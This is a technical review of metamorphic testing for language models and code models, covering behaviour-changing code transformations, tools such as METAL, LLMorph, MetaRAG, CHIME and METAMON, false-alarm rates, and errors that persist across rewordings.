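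GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are well behind current coding models, and in this experiment they had to write a repair without running it. A coding agent can run the tests, see a failure and try again, so it may recover from many of the failures these studies report.

### Transformations that change behaviour

All these comparisons assume that the original and altered programs behave the same. Hort and colleagues checked this for 39 published transformations from four projects. They applied the transformations to C and C++ functions from Devign, a dataset for detecting security vulnerabilities, and examined up to 20 results per transformation by hand. They found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code did.

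One transformation moved the declaration of a loop counter inside a loop. In simplified form, it turned this code

```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) { load(i); }
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) { check(i); }
```

into this:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) { load(i); }
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) { check(i); }
```

The counter now exists only inside the first loop, so the second loop refers to an undefined variable.

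Hort and colleagues rejected a transformation if it produced even one wrong result, so the share of faulty test programs could be much lower than 23 in 39. Some of the rejected transformations may also work on the code they were designed for. For example, one renaming tool didn't handle unusual features of Devign's functions, such as embedded assembly code.

The other 16 transformations changed the verdicts of two vulnerability detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, in 49% of cases, close to the 50% expected if a coin toss decided every verdict. VulBERTa classified about 65% of the original functions correctly, and PLBART about 62%. Taking a majority vote over the original and altered versions of each function lowered these figures to about 51% and 48%.

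Other published rules have similar problems. As written, three of the rules in MT-LAPR can change what a Java program does.

| Rule | Case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| `x = a - x` becomes `x -= a` | If a is 10 and x is 3, the result changes from 7 to −7 |
| `a / b` becomes `a * (1 / b)` | With whole numbers, `6 / 2` is 3 but `6 * (1 / 2)` is 0 |
| A for loop becomes a while loop, with the counter's update at the end | A "continue" statement skips the update, so the loop may never end |

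Such a change adds a second bug, and the repair fails unless the model fixes both. These three rules account for only 18 of the 129 failures in the single-change tests on Defects4J, so they can't explain most of the drop there. They could matter more in programs that combine several changes.

The weakest check for invalid transformations is parsing, which confirms only that the code is grammatical. All of CCTest's altered prompts parsed, but one of its transformations, which replaces `if ignore:` with `if ignore == (b == b):`, can change a program's behavior. In Python, if `ignore` is 5, the original condition holds but the new one doesn't, because 5 counts as true but isn't equal to `True`.

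A compiler also catches undefined variables and mismatched types. It would reject the faulty loop in Hort and colleagues' example but accept all three faulty rules in the table.

A stronger check runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the outputs. This can expose all three faulty rules if some input reaches the altered code and triggers the difference. In a repair study, the altered program must also keep the original bug. It should fail the same tests in the same way as the original and pass all the others.

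Equivalence checking goes further by trying to prove that two programs produce the same output for every input. Tools can often do this for short functions or loops that run a limited number of times. Another option is to prove once that a transformation is valid under stated conditions. The for-loop rule, for example, requires that the loop body have no "continue" that would skip the update. Swapping two statements requires, among other things, that neither changes anything the other uses. Hort and colleagues recommend a shared library of transformations with proofs of this kind.

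## Mass test runs and hand checks of the alarms

A compiler or test suite can reject some invalid rewrites of a program, but ordinary text has no such check. So when a tester runs thousands of rewordings and the answers change, somebody has to read the pairs to find out how many of these alarms are real. An early large study skipped this step, but a later one did it for almost a thousand alarms.

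### METAL and the attack success rate

Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023), in *METAL*, built a framework that generates tests in bulk from five templates.

| Template | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Both versions get the same output | Swapping letters in a review doesn't change its sentiment |
| Discrepancy | The outputs differ | Replacing words with their antonyms changes the sentiment |
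| Distance | The outputs differ by no more than a set amount | Summaries of both versions stay similar |
| Set equivalence | A whole set of outputs matches the original | The user's age or gender doesn't affect whether a text counts as toxic |
| Set distance | A whole set of outputs stays close to the original | Repeated requests produce similar summaries |

The tester fills in a template by picking a task and one of 13 changes to the text, from deleting letters to replacing sentences. Hyun and colleagues made 273 relations this way and ran them on 900 texts, including Amazon reviews and news articles. They tested Google's PaLM, GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2 model.

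The reported attack success rate is the number of violations divided by the number of tests. Ten relations run on 100 inputs make 1,000 tests, so 200 violations give a rate of 20%. The rate counts every violation as a successful attack on the model, whether or not the test was fair.

Violation rates were generally lower for classification than for tasks with free-text output. Llama 2 had the highest rate on every robustness task but one, and reached 99% on summaries. The exception was listing the ten main pieces of information in a text. When Llama 2 failed to interpret that request, it often returned generic recommendations and instructions, which kept its outputs similar and its violation rate low.

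Some of the tests were unreadable. One turned the review "Nothing - All good for purpose." into "Nohin! All od fr purpe" and counted the model's switch from positive to negative as a violation. Language models wrote some of the other variants, including one that changed "really bad for the body" in a question to "truly regretful for the dead body".

To allow for this, Hyun and colleagues multiplied each relation's success rate by a score for how close the changed text stayed to the original. In an example from *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025), a relation with a success rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, while one with a success rate of 0.68 and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07. This moves garbled tests down the ranking, but a tester still can't tell from the score which violations are real.

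### LLMorph's half a million tests

Cho and colleagues first searched the literature and found 1,024 papers. They kept the 44 that applied explicit metamorphic relations to language software, and extracted 191 relations for 24 tasks. All 44 papers date from 2018 or later. Most of the relations require equivalent outputs, and the next largest group requires different ones.

The team implemented 36 of the relations in a tool called LLMorph and tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, an open model. They used four tasks:

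- answering questions about a passage
- natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither
- scoring the sentiment of film reviews
- relation extraction, which means naming how two things in a text are related

For each task, they drew 1,000 items from a labelled dataset. Simple functions introduced changes such as typos, and Hermes 2 wrote the paraphrases and other complex variants, including those used to test Hermes 2 itself.

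Cho and colleagues report 561,267 tests, each with a source input and at least one follow-up. Their results tables add up to slightly fewer, 549,548. On average, a relation was violated in 18% of its tests. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3 and 21% for Hermes 2, but it varied far more between relations than between models.

| Change to the input | Required output | Violations |
|---|---|---|
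| Combine "A implies B" and "B implies C" | A doesn't contradict C | 0% |
| None | Same | 10% |
| Change capital letters | Same | 10% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Misspell words | Same | 20% |
| Replace words with antonyms | Different | 27% |
| Remove keywords | Different | 39% |
| Swap the two things in a one-way relation | Opposite relation | 80% |

The first relation is very easy to satisfy, because only an answer of "contradiction" breaks it. The last is much stricter. If a model says that Anna is Ben's mother, it must say that Ben is Anna's child when the tester swaps the names.

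### How many of the alarms were real

The study's introduction describes a hand check of 937 violations with "an average true positive (FP) rate of around 60%". FP usually stands for false positive, so the figure could be either rate. The results section reports that 62% of the alarms were true and 38% were false, so the introduction means the true positive rate.

The results section also gives the number of violations as 967, which fits the sampling plan better. The team drew three violations for each combination of model, task and relation. Three models and 108 pairings of task and relation would give at most 972 violations, and a few combinations probably had fewer than three to draw.

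Under this plan, a relation that broke ten times counts as much in the average as one that broke thousands of times on the same task, so a tester who ran the whole suite might see a precision other than 62%. Three of the researchers also divided the sample among themselves, and they don't report how often two of them would have agreed.

In the tool paper *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) report that 0% to 70% of alarms were false, depending on the relation and the task. Earlier studies of translation, question answering and other language software had reported 0% to 57%. Cho and colleagues conclude that language models don't make the problem substantially worse.

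### What caused the false alarms

Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. Some changed the meaning too much, as when LLMorph changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Others changed the meaning too little for a relation that required a different output. For example, removing a keyword from a long passage needn't change the answer to a question about another part of it.

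A change can also be valid for one task and invalid for another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in "What's the tallest building?" should not change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise its sentiment score by more than the 0.1 difference that LLMorph allows.

The second main cause was the comparison of outputs. LLMorph uses a small language model to measure the similarity of two free-text answers, and treats them as equivalent at 0.8 or above and as different at 0.4 or below. By this description, a pair that scores 0.6 counts as neither, so it would violate a relation that requires equivalent answers as well as one that requires different answers. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the comparison didn't recognise "unknown" and a similar reply as equivalent. Natural language inference avoided this problem because the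 model chooses among three fixed labels.

An ambiguous source text can have two acceptable answers. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gives one relation and then the other has made no mistake. Such cases accounted for 24% of the false alarms in relation extraction.

Ambiguity can even make it hard to tell whether an alarm is real. Cho and colleagues demonstrate LLMorph with a passage in which a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, followed by the question "What geological features formed by glaciers?" GPT-4o answered "unknown", then "cirque" after the tool inserted extra spaces. Glaciers carve cirques out of mountainsides, but the team counts "cirque" as wrong on the grounds that cirques form glaciers and not the reverse. The prompt restricted the model to the passage, which supports "unknown", but "cirque" is a true answer to the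 question, which lacks a verb.

### Filtering out bad tests

A tester can remove some invalid tests before running them. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) uses a model trained on natural language inference to check whether the original text implies the variant and whether the variant implies the original. Both probabilities must exceed a threshold. If the filter checked only whether the original implies the variant, it could accept "The acting was superb" as a variant of "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak", even though the shorter sentence has lost the criticism. A second filter rejects variants that read much less naturally than the original.

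Chen and Besenk report the raw attack success rate separately from the number of verified failures. A verified failure is a changed prediction on a variant that passed both filters. Human annotators found that most accepted variants kept their correct label.

The filter can still give a high score to a bad variant. One of the study's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The pair scores 0.65 for shared meaning, not far below the 0.74 for a pair that only replaces "superb" with "good". A sentiment model would probably be right to label the "terrible" version differently from the original.

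*LGMT* tries to avoid the problem by changing a logical formula first and then having a language model translate it into English. One rule adds "or" and a false statement to a conclusion, which doesn't affect whether the conclusion is true. It can produce sentences like "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one." The rule is exact, so only the translation can change the meaning.

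### Comparison with labelled answers

LLMorph's datasets came with reference answers, so Cho and colleagues could mark every source answer and compare the two kinds of testing. The table gives rounded shares of all tests.

| | Relation held | Relation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Source answer correct | 53% | 11% |
| Source answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

The labels exposed a wrong source answer in about 37% of tests. In 27%, the relation held and so missed the error. In 11% of all tests, the relation broke although the source answer was correct. The introduction describes this figure as "11% of failures missed by traditional testing", which reads like a share of the failures.

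Some of the violations in that 11% were false alarms. In others the follow-up answer was wrong, as when GPT-4 correctly answered "neutral" for a pair of sentences and then "entailment" for a paraphrase. A tester with labels could have caught that error too, because a valid paraphrase keeps the label "neutral". The team missed it in the labelled test only because they marked just the source answers. For relations that require the same output, much of the benefit therefore comes from the new inputs.

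The published shares also make it possible to calculate how often an alarm went off for wrong and for correct source answers.

| Task | Violations | Wrong source answers | Alarms among wrong answers | Alarms among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 12% | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| Natural language inference | 17% | 29% | 21% | 18% |
| Sentiment | 25% | 18% | 28% | 27% |
| Relation extraction | 32% | 87% | 34% | 31% |

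Within each task, the relations broke almost as often when the source answer was correct as when it was wrong, so a single violation was very weak evidence of an error. These figures pool all the relations, and some may predict errors better individually. Methods such as MetaQA also combine the verdicts on about ten variants before they raise an alarm, whereas LLMorph evaluates each test separately.

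The 87% for relation extraction is probably much too high. Several relations can be correct for the same pair, but the team chose one at random as the reference answer.

### Why a violation rate is not an error rate

The same table shows that a violation rate can be misleading. Sentiment analysis had twice as many violations as question answering but fewer wrong answers, so a tester without labels who ranked the two tasks by violations would have put them in the wrong order.

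The violation rate also depends on which relations the tester picks. Changing capital letters, changing the tense and switching between singular and plural each broke the relation in 10% of tests. Replacing words with antonyms, removing keywords and adding a negation did so in 27% to 39%. On the same models, a suite of only the first three relations would have a violation rate of 10% and a suite of only the other three would average 31%, so the overall 18% reflects the choice of these 36 relations as much as the models.

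The average error rate over two wordings is at least half the share of genuine violations, but this holds only for relations that require the same answer to both. The true error rate can be far higher than this minimum.

Violation rates are more useful for comparing versions of one system. Terragni suggests rerunning the same suite whenever the model, the prompt or the setting changes and tracking the failure rate. If the relations stay the same, many of the false alarms should recur in every version and largely cancel out, but a new model that phrases its answers differently can make the comparison of outputs less reliable. A fall in the rate can also mean that the model now repeats its errors more consistently.

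### Repeating the tests

One of LLMorph's relations sends the same input twice and requires the same output. This relation was violated in 10% of tests. Random variation can easily produce such a rate. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time will give different answers in 9.5% of pairs. Some of the violations may also come from how the outputs were compared.

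The violation rate on unchanged inputs is the baseline for the other relations. Changing capitalization did not raise the rate above this baseline, while paraphrasing raised it by about seven percentage points. The comparison is approximate because the unchanged inputs included a larger share of relation extraction, the task with the most violations. With the same mix of tasks, the baseline would probably be somewhat lower.

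Cho and colleagues checked for random variation by rerunning each of 99,099 failed tests nine times. Of these tests, 28% failed in all ten runs, 62% failed in at least six, and 8% failed only in the first. They conclude that random variation is not a major concern.

The reruns show that many violations recur, but they don't measure how often a different wording has a larger effect than chance. A tester would have to run both inputs repeatedly to measure that, as Zheng and colleagues recommend. The reruns also left out tests that had passed the first time, some of which would have failed on another run.

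A failure that recurs is not necessarily real. Among the violations the team had checked by hand, 21% of the true alarms failed in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty change to the input, since the same faulty input is used in every run. At most 11% of the false alarms caused by the comparison of outputs failed every time. Keeping only the violations that always recur would therefore remove most of the comparison errors but retain a disproportionate number of tests with faulty inputs.

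The *LGMT* team limited random variation by setting the temperature to 0 for every model except the reasoning models, whose providers restrict the setting.

### Choosing which relations to run first

A random sample of 385 tests is enough to estimate a violation rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. *LGMT* generated 76,298 candidate tests but ran only 3,091, with at least 400 for each main type of relation. Finding rare failures takes more tests, so several studies look for the relations that produce the most violations for the money spent.

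In 2025, Hyun and colleagues searched for groups of 3 to 30 relations using genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter the best solutions found so far. Each relation could combine up to four changes to the text. They favored groups with a high success rate, weighted by similarity to the original, and few tokens. On Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all four algorithms found better groups than random search. Three changes appeared in the best groups throughout: writing "meet" as "m33t", adding random words and replacing words with synonyms.

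Each run of a search algorithm uses about 3.5 million tokens, so the search is worthwhile only if the tester uses the chosen group many times. The search also optimises for violations rather than confirmed faults. Some violations may be false alarms, because a synonym can change the meaning of a text even when the text as a whole stays very similar.

*Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (Giramata, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) ranks metamorphic relations without running the model. The tests add, remove or replace attributes such as ethnicity and require the sentiment of the response to stay the same. One pair of inputs consists of requests for loan assessments of a male and then a female applicant. Relations rank higher when their source and follow-up inputs differ more in wording, meaning, tone and other features. On GPT-4 and Llama 3, this order raised the fault detection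 rate by 22% over a random order and came within 5% of an order based on known violations.

The study compared only eleven relations, two of which have identical definitions. Its method subtracts similarity from 1, but its worked example adds similarity, which would raise the score when inputs are alike. Inputs that differ more are also more likely to warrant different responses, so a high rank may partly reflect false alarms.

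Chen and Besenk estimate how much each word influences a model's prediction, then alter the most influential word or insert a distracting one. On small models trained for a single task, this produced 2.3 times as many verified failures as simpler ways of changing the text. Of the three methods, only this one filters out invalid variants before counting failures, but the best estimates of influence require access to the model's internals.

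Cho and colleagues used their hand check to recommend three relations with many violations and few false alarms: inserting words, swapping the two things in a one-way relation, and putting a review's nouns and adjectives in capitals, which should strengthen its sentiment. Swapping and capitalizing each applied to only one task, so the sampling plan provided at most nine checked alarms for each. Even if all nine were real, the overall share of real alarms could be as low as about 72%. The capitals relation is also debatable, since many readers would accept the same score for "a great film" and "a GREAT FILM".

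## Trials inside working applications

A company that builds a chatbot on its own manuals has to check answers that no public dataset covers. Such chatbots usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the company's documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model may still misread a passage or add something the documents don't contain.

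### Checking an answer against the retrieved text

*MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025), developed at the car-parts maker Forvia, tests the answers of these systems. It borrows MetaQA's method of rewriting an answer with synonyms and antonyms, but checks the rewritten versions against the retrieved passages instead of the model's own knowledge.

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims without correcting them.
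2. For each claim, a model writes several versions with the same meaning and equally many with the opposite meaning.
3. A model receives each version together with the passages and replies "yes" (they support it), "no" (they contradict it) or "not sure".
4. As in MetaQA, the claim's score is the average over its replies: 1 for each that counts against the claim, 0 for each that supports it and 0.5 for each "not sure".
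5. The whole answer gets the score of its worst claim, and a score of 0.5 raises an alarm.

In an invented example from the paper, a user asks whether pregnant women can take ibuprofen for back pain, and the chatbot answers that it is safe throughout pregnancy. According to the retrieved text, women should not take it in the third trimester. The claim's score is 0.92, which could come from replies like these:

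| Version of the claim | Meaning | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen is safe at every stage of pregnancy | Same | No | 1 |
| Women can safely take ibuprofen at any point in pregnancy | Same | No | 1 |
| Ibuprofen poses no danger during pregnancy | Same | Not sure | 0.5 |
| Ibuprofen is not safe throughout pregnancy | Opposite | Yes | 1 |
| Ibuprofen is unsafe during part of pregnancy | Opposite | Yes | 1 |
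| It is false that ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy | Opposite | Yes | 1 |

The total is 5.5, and 5.5/6 is about 0.92.

The worst claim decides the outcome, so correct statements elsewhere in the answer can't hide a false one. But longer answers are more likely to raise a false alarm. If each correct claim independently had a 2% chance of reaching the threshold, a correct answer with ten claims would raise a false alarm 18% of the time.

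If the passages don't mention a claim, every reply should be "not sure", which gives a score of exactly 0.5, the same as the threshold. Sok and colleagues describe the alarm rule in one place as a score above the threshold and in another as a score at or above it, and only the second would flag such a claim. They suggest a stricter threshold of 0.3 for sensitive topics such as pregnancy and asylum, but did not test it.

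### What 67 answers can show

The test used 23 internal company documents, including policy manuals, procedural guidelines and analytical reports. Annotators labelled 67 answers, of which 31 contained a hallucination. Sok and colleagues tried 26 settings, varying the models, the temperature and the number of versions. Precision ranged from 76% to 96% and recall from 81% to 100%. The setting with the highest F1 score caught all 31 hallucinations and raised four false alarms. Over five reruns, its precision averaged 84.6%, down from 88.5%, and its recall averaged 98.7%, down from 100%. Some decline is normal after picking the best of 26 settings on the same answers.

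The models can't have memorised private documents, so the test shows that the method can work on unfamiliar material, though not precisely how well. Four false alarms among 36 correct answers is a rate of 11%, but with so few answers the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 26%. Nearly half the test answers were wrong, which would be a very high share for a chatbot in use. If only 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong and the check performed as in its best run, it would flag all 50 along with about 106 correct ones, a precision of 32%.

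The way the team prepared the answers may also have made the test easier. A language model labelled each answer before people reviewed it, which could have steered the reviewers towards the verdicts a model would reach. To balance the set, the team edited some answers by adding or removing unsupported details, and a planted detail may be easier to spot than a genuine misreading.

Sok and colleagues did not compare their method with any other. The obvious comparison would be with asking a model once whether the passages support each claim, without writing any variants. Nobody outside the company can make that comparison on the same documents, but others could make it on a public dataset such as RAGTruth, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that every detector they tried performed close to chance.

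### Answers about bug reports

In *ChatGPT Inaccuracy Mitigation during Technical Report Understanding*, Tamanna, Uddin and colleagues (2024) present CHIME, a system that answers programmers' questions about bug reports and tries to correct its own mistakes. They wrote 412 questions about 80 complex reports from two open-source projects, OpenJ9 (which runs Java programs) and Elasticsearch (a search engine). GPT-3.5 with ordinary retrieval answered 36.4% of the questions correctly, and CHIME answered 66.7%.

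Only part of that gain comes from metamorphic testing. CHIME also sorts each report's contents into a database and rewrites vague questions before answering them. Its metamorphic step then queries the model with three rewordings of the question and compares the answers. Another step queries the model with follow-up questions about the first answer. The table shows the result of adding each part alone to ordinary retrieval.

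| Added part | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 36.4% |
| Sorting the reports' contents | 48.1% |
| Rewriting the question | 42.5% |
| Follow-up questions | 37.9% |
| Metamorphic step | 48.5% |
| Follow-up questions, then metamorphic step | 43.0% |
| All of CHIME | 66.7% |

The metamorphic step helped most on its own, and putting the follow-up questions before it cut its benefit by almost half. Tamanna and colleagues kept both because they thought the combination might be more useful on other projects.

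In one case, the question was whether Elasticsearch needs the UseG1GC option at startup. The first answer was no, and the follow-up questions didn't change it. The three rewordings of the question got one no and two yeses, so CHIME changed the answer to yes. That agrees with the title of the bug report, a request for OpenJ9 to accept the option so that Elasticsearch can start.

Correction is easiest for yes/no questions, because if one answer is wrong, the other must be right. The metamorphic step raised accuracy on these questions from 49% to 69%, but only from 31% to 38% on questions asking for a specific fact.

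A program graded all the answers and counted a summary as correct if it was similar enough to the reference, so some accepted summaries may contain errors. In a separate study, 31 people compared CHIME's answers with those from ChatGPT alone and preferred CHIME's 60% of the time. They saw only questions that both had answered correctly, so this result concerns how useful the answers were, not how accurate.

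### Challenging advice about software libraries

Tanzil, Khan and Uddin (2024), in *ChatGPT Incorrectness Detection in Software Reviews*, tested a tool called CID on ChatGPT's advice about software libraries. They gave ChatGPT 100 posts from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow and asked it to judge, from each post alone, questions such as how easy a library is to use. ChatGPT then broke its answers into 341 separate explanations. The team labelled 276 of them (81%) correct.

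CID tests each explanation with three questions, beginning "Why", "How" and "Really". It then repeats them in a harder form, adding a redundant clause that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "I heard that AI has made tremendous advancements". A classifier predicts whether the explanation is correct from 24 similarity scores between the explanation, the questions and the replies. The classifier must be trained on labelled examples, which the other methods in this section don't need.

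The best classifier had a precision of 0.74 and a recall and accuracy of 0.75. Accepting every explanation would give an accuracy of 0.81 but catch no errors.

The reported recall is probably an average over correct and incorrect explanations, weighted by their numbers, so it doesn't mean that CID caught three-quarters of the wrong explanations. Recall averaged this way equals accuracy, and the two are equal for all three classifiers the team tried. If so, the published figures are consistent with CID catching about 20 of the 65 wrong explanations and flagging about 40 correct ones. Flagging 60 explanations at random would have caught about 11 wrong ones.

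Tanzil and colleagues also examined the misclassified explanations. In some cases ChatGPT admitted its mistake in reply to every challenge. These replies resembled each other, and CID could treat the similarity as a sign that the explanation was correct. The team attributes 24% of the misclassifications to this weakness in measuring similarity.

### Comparing documentation with behaviour

*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) uses a language model to find places where a program's documentation doesn't match its behavior. It tests the model's verdicts with a metamorphic relation.

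METAMON first uses a tool called EvoSuite to run the program and record its output as a test. In one example, a method should return the package name "line" when given "line.separator", but a planted bug makes it return "ine", so the recorded test asserts that the output equals "ine". METAMON shows the model the documentation and this test, and asks whether the assertion is correct, incorrect or undecidable. It then asks the same about the opposite assertion, that the output does not equal "ine". If the model accepts one assertion, it must reject the other.

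METAMON prompts the model with each question five times. A reply adds 1 to the total if it implies that the program matches its documentation, subtracts 1 if it implies a mismatch, and adds nothing if it is "undecidable". The score is the total divided by ten, the number of replies, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the model rejects the "ine" assertion four times and is undecided once, then accepts the opposite assertion three times and rejects it twice. The score is (−4 − 3 + 2)/10, or −0.5, which points to a mismatch.

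Lee and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on 9,482 pairs of tests and documentation from five Java projects. In half of the pairs, the test had recorded the effect of a planted bug. Flagging every pair that scored −0.1 or lower caught about 2,280 mismatches and raised about 880 false alarms, for a precision of 72.2% and a recall of 48.0%. Lowering the threshold to −0.4 raised precision to 92.6% but reduced recall to 19.9%. Precision would be lower at either threshold in a project where most of the documentation is accurate.

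When the team used only the original question, a low score was no better than chance at identifying a mismatch. The opposite question alone ranked the pairs almost as well as both questions together, with rank correlations of −0.991 and −0.992 between the score and the share of mismatches. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking a better question rather than comparing two answers.

In 21 cases, METAMON gave a high-confidence verdict that a faulty output matched the documentation. Lee and colleagues attribute 16 of these to weak reasoning. In one, some of GPT-3.5's replies treated 1/2 as smaller than 1/3. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the prompts for such cases, the average score fell to −0.156, on the correct side of the threshold.

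### What an outside anchor changes

MetaRAG and METAMON compare a model's output or verdict with a retrieved passage or a program's recorded output, neither of which the model produced. Text-to-SQL checks have a similar outside reference when they run queries on a real database. Like Drowzee's stored facts, such a reference can expose an error that the model repeats every time. CHIME has a weaker outside reference because, although it searches the database again for each rewording, its metamorphic step compares only the resulting answers.

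MetaRAG can still misjudge an answer when the retrieved passages are wrong, because it checks the answer against the same three passages that the chatbot received and can't detect that a better document exists. Suppose a company raises its hotel allowance from €120 to €150, but the search returns the old policy. MetaRAG would accept "€120" and flag "€150", even though €150 is correct.

Tamanna and colleagues traced 61% of CHIME's remaining errors to unclear questions that led to faulty database searches. Testers can apply metamorphic relations to the search itself. A tool called MeTMaP does this with sets of three related sentences. Zheng and colleagues report that it exposed widespread false matches, in which the search ranked a sentence with a similar structure above one with the right meaning.

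An executed test is more reliable evidence than a passage of text, because running the program shows what it does. The model still has to interpret the documentation, though, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the documentation or the program is wrong.

### Cost and delay

MetaRAG sends a new query for every version of every claim and repeats the retrieved passages in each query, so it processes far more text than the answer contains. The median answer in the Forvia test was 83 tokens long.

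| Versions of each kind | Tokens per check | Seconds per check | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29,000–37,000 | 1.8–3.5 | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 74,000–90,000 | 3.5–7.7 | 89% | 90% |

The ranges and averages cover all the settings that Sok and colleagues tried. Using more versions led to fewer false alarms but more missed hallucinations. The delay stayed at a few seconds because many queries ran at the same time. By comparison, MetaQA used about 1,600 tokens per question with GPT-4o, for short answers and without passages.

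The other methods also multiply the number of queries. CHIME's metamorphic step adds three questions per answer. CID asks six questions for each explanation, or about 20 per answer, plus the queries used to write the challenges. METAMON needs ten replies for each test, but it can run overnight, whereas a chatbot's user has to wait for the check or see an unchecked answer first.

### Use in production

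There is little public evidence that organisations run such checks on language models in production. Terragni names Meta, NASA and Google as users of metamorphic testing, but the cited reports date from 2015 to 2021 and concern conventional software. MetaRAG's results come from a prototype that Sok worked on during an internship at Forvia. CHIME came closer to regular use. Two of its developers worked at IBM and helped maintain OpenJ9, and in 2024 the project's industrial partner was working on deploying it in Slack.

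Terragni advises companies not to wait for the research to mature. They could start by writing five to ten relations for their own product and adding them to the automated tests that already run whenever a developer changes the code.

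## Errors that survive every rewording

The share of errors that a model repeats under every variant limits the recall of any metamorphic check. In most attempts to measure that share, researchers have asked a model the same question many times, and in a few they have reworded it.

### Counting the errors a model repeats

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model repeats every time, though not always in the same words. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) identify these errors in four steps.

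1. The model answers a question at temperature 0.
2. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, compares the answer with the reference answer. Tan and colleagues discard refusals and keep the wrong answers. A hand review of 300 grades found one mistake.
3. The model answers the same question 15 more times at temperature 0.5.
4. A program checks whether the 16 answers all imply one another. If they do, the error is self-consistent. If even one answer differs in meaning, the error is inconsistent.

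The experiments covered five versions of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from SciQ, a science dataset, and TriviaQA, a trivia quiz. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's mistakes, which makes a more accurate model harder to check.

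The number of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling settings. Suppose a model at temperature 1 answers "Sydney" 80% of the time and "Canberra" 20%. Temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, so "Sydney" comes up 94% of the time. All 15 samples then match in 40% of cases, compared with 3.5% at temperature 1. Some errors may therefore count as self-consistent even though the model gives another answer substantial probability. Conversely, one different answer among the 15 samples is enough for a nearly stable error to be classed as inconsistent.

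### How detectors handle the two kinds of error

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers disagree in meaning. A program groups the samples by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. If six of ten answers name Sydney and four name Canberra, H is 0.67. If all ten name Sydney, H is zero, the lowest possible score.

Tan and colleagues compared semantic entropy with other detectors on two test sets for each model. The errors in one set were all self-consistent, and those in the other were all inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

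| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy collapses on the second set largely because of how the set is defined. Every error in it had already produced 15 matching answers at temperature 0.5, the same temperature at which semantic entropy draws its ten samples. Nearly all these errors will therefore score zero, and no correct answer can score lower. Because AUROC counts a tie as half, it would be 0.46 if about 92% of the correct answers also scored zero.

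The detectors in the other rows don't compare samples, so their results are more informative. They also did worse on self-consistent errors, for all four models tested. Asking the model to judge its own answer scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on these errors, depending on the model and the questions. MetaQA, which relies on this kind of judgement, missed about half of GPT-4o's errors.

### Resampling is not rewording

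Tan and colleagues sampled answers to a single wording, so their results don't directly limit what a paraphrase or negation test can catch. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 whether 3691 is prime, it kept answering no, but its answer to a question about the number's divisors contradicted this. Related questions like this will expose some self-consistent errors but not others.

Research on high-certainty hallucinations shows how different the two kinds of stability can be. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then put a short text before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, prepare for a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Some answers became wrong, and 10% to 40% of these hallucinations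 were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, for hallucinations on questions whose answers the model knows.

A metamorphic test would catch every error that Simhi and colleagues selected, because the model had answered the plain question correctly and the added text doesn't change the right answer. An error made with high certainty under one wording may therefore disappear under another. Of the questions that produced a confident error with either of the two added texts, only 7% to 36% did so with both, though this was well above chance.

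### Wrong answers under paraphrase

*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) defines paraphrastic consistency as the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem either both right or both wrong. A model with 80% accuracy has a paraphrastic consistency of at least 68%. Consistency is this low when the model has the same 80% chance of success on every problem, so that all its errors depend on the wording. At 100% consistency, none of its errors depend on the wording.

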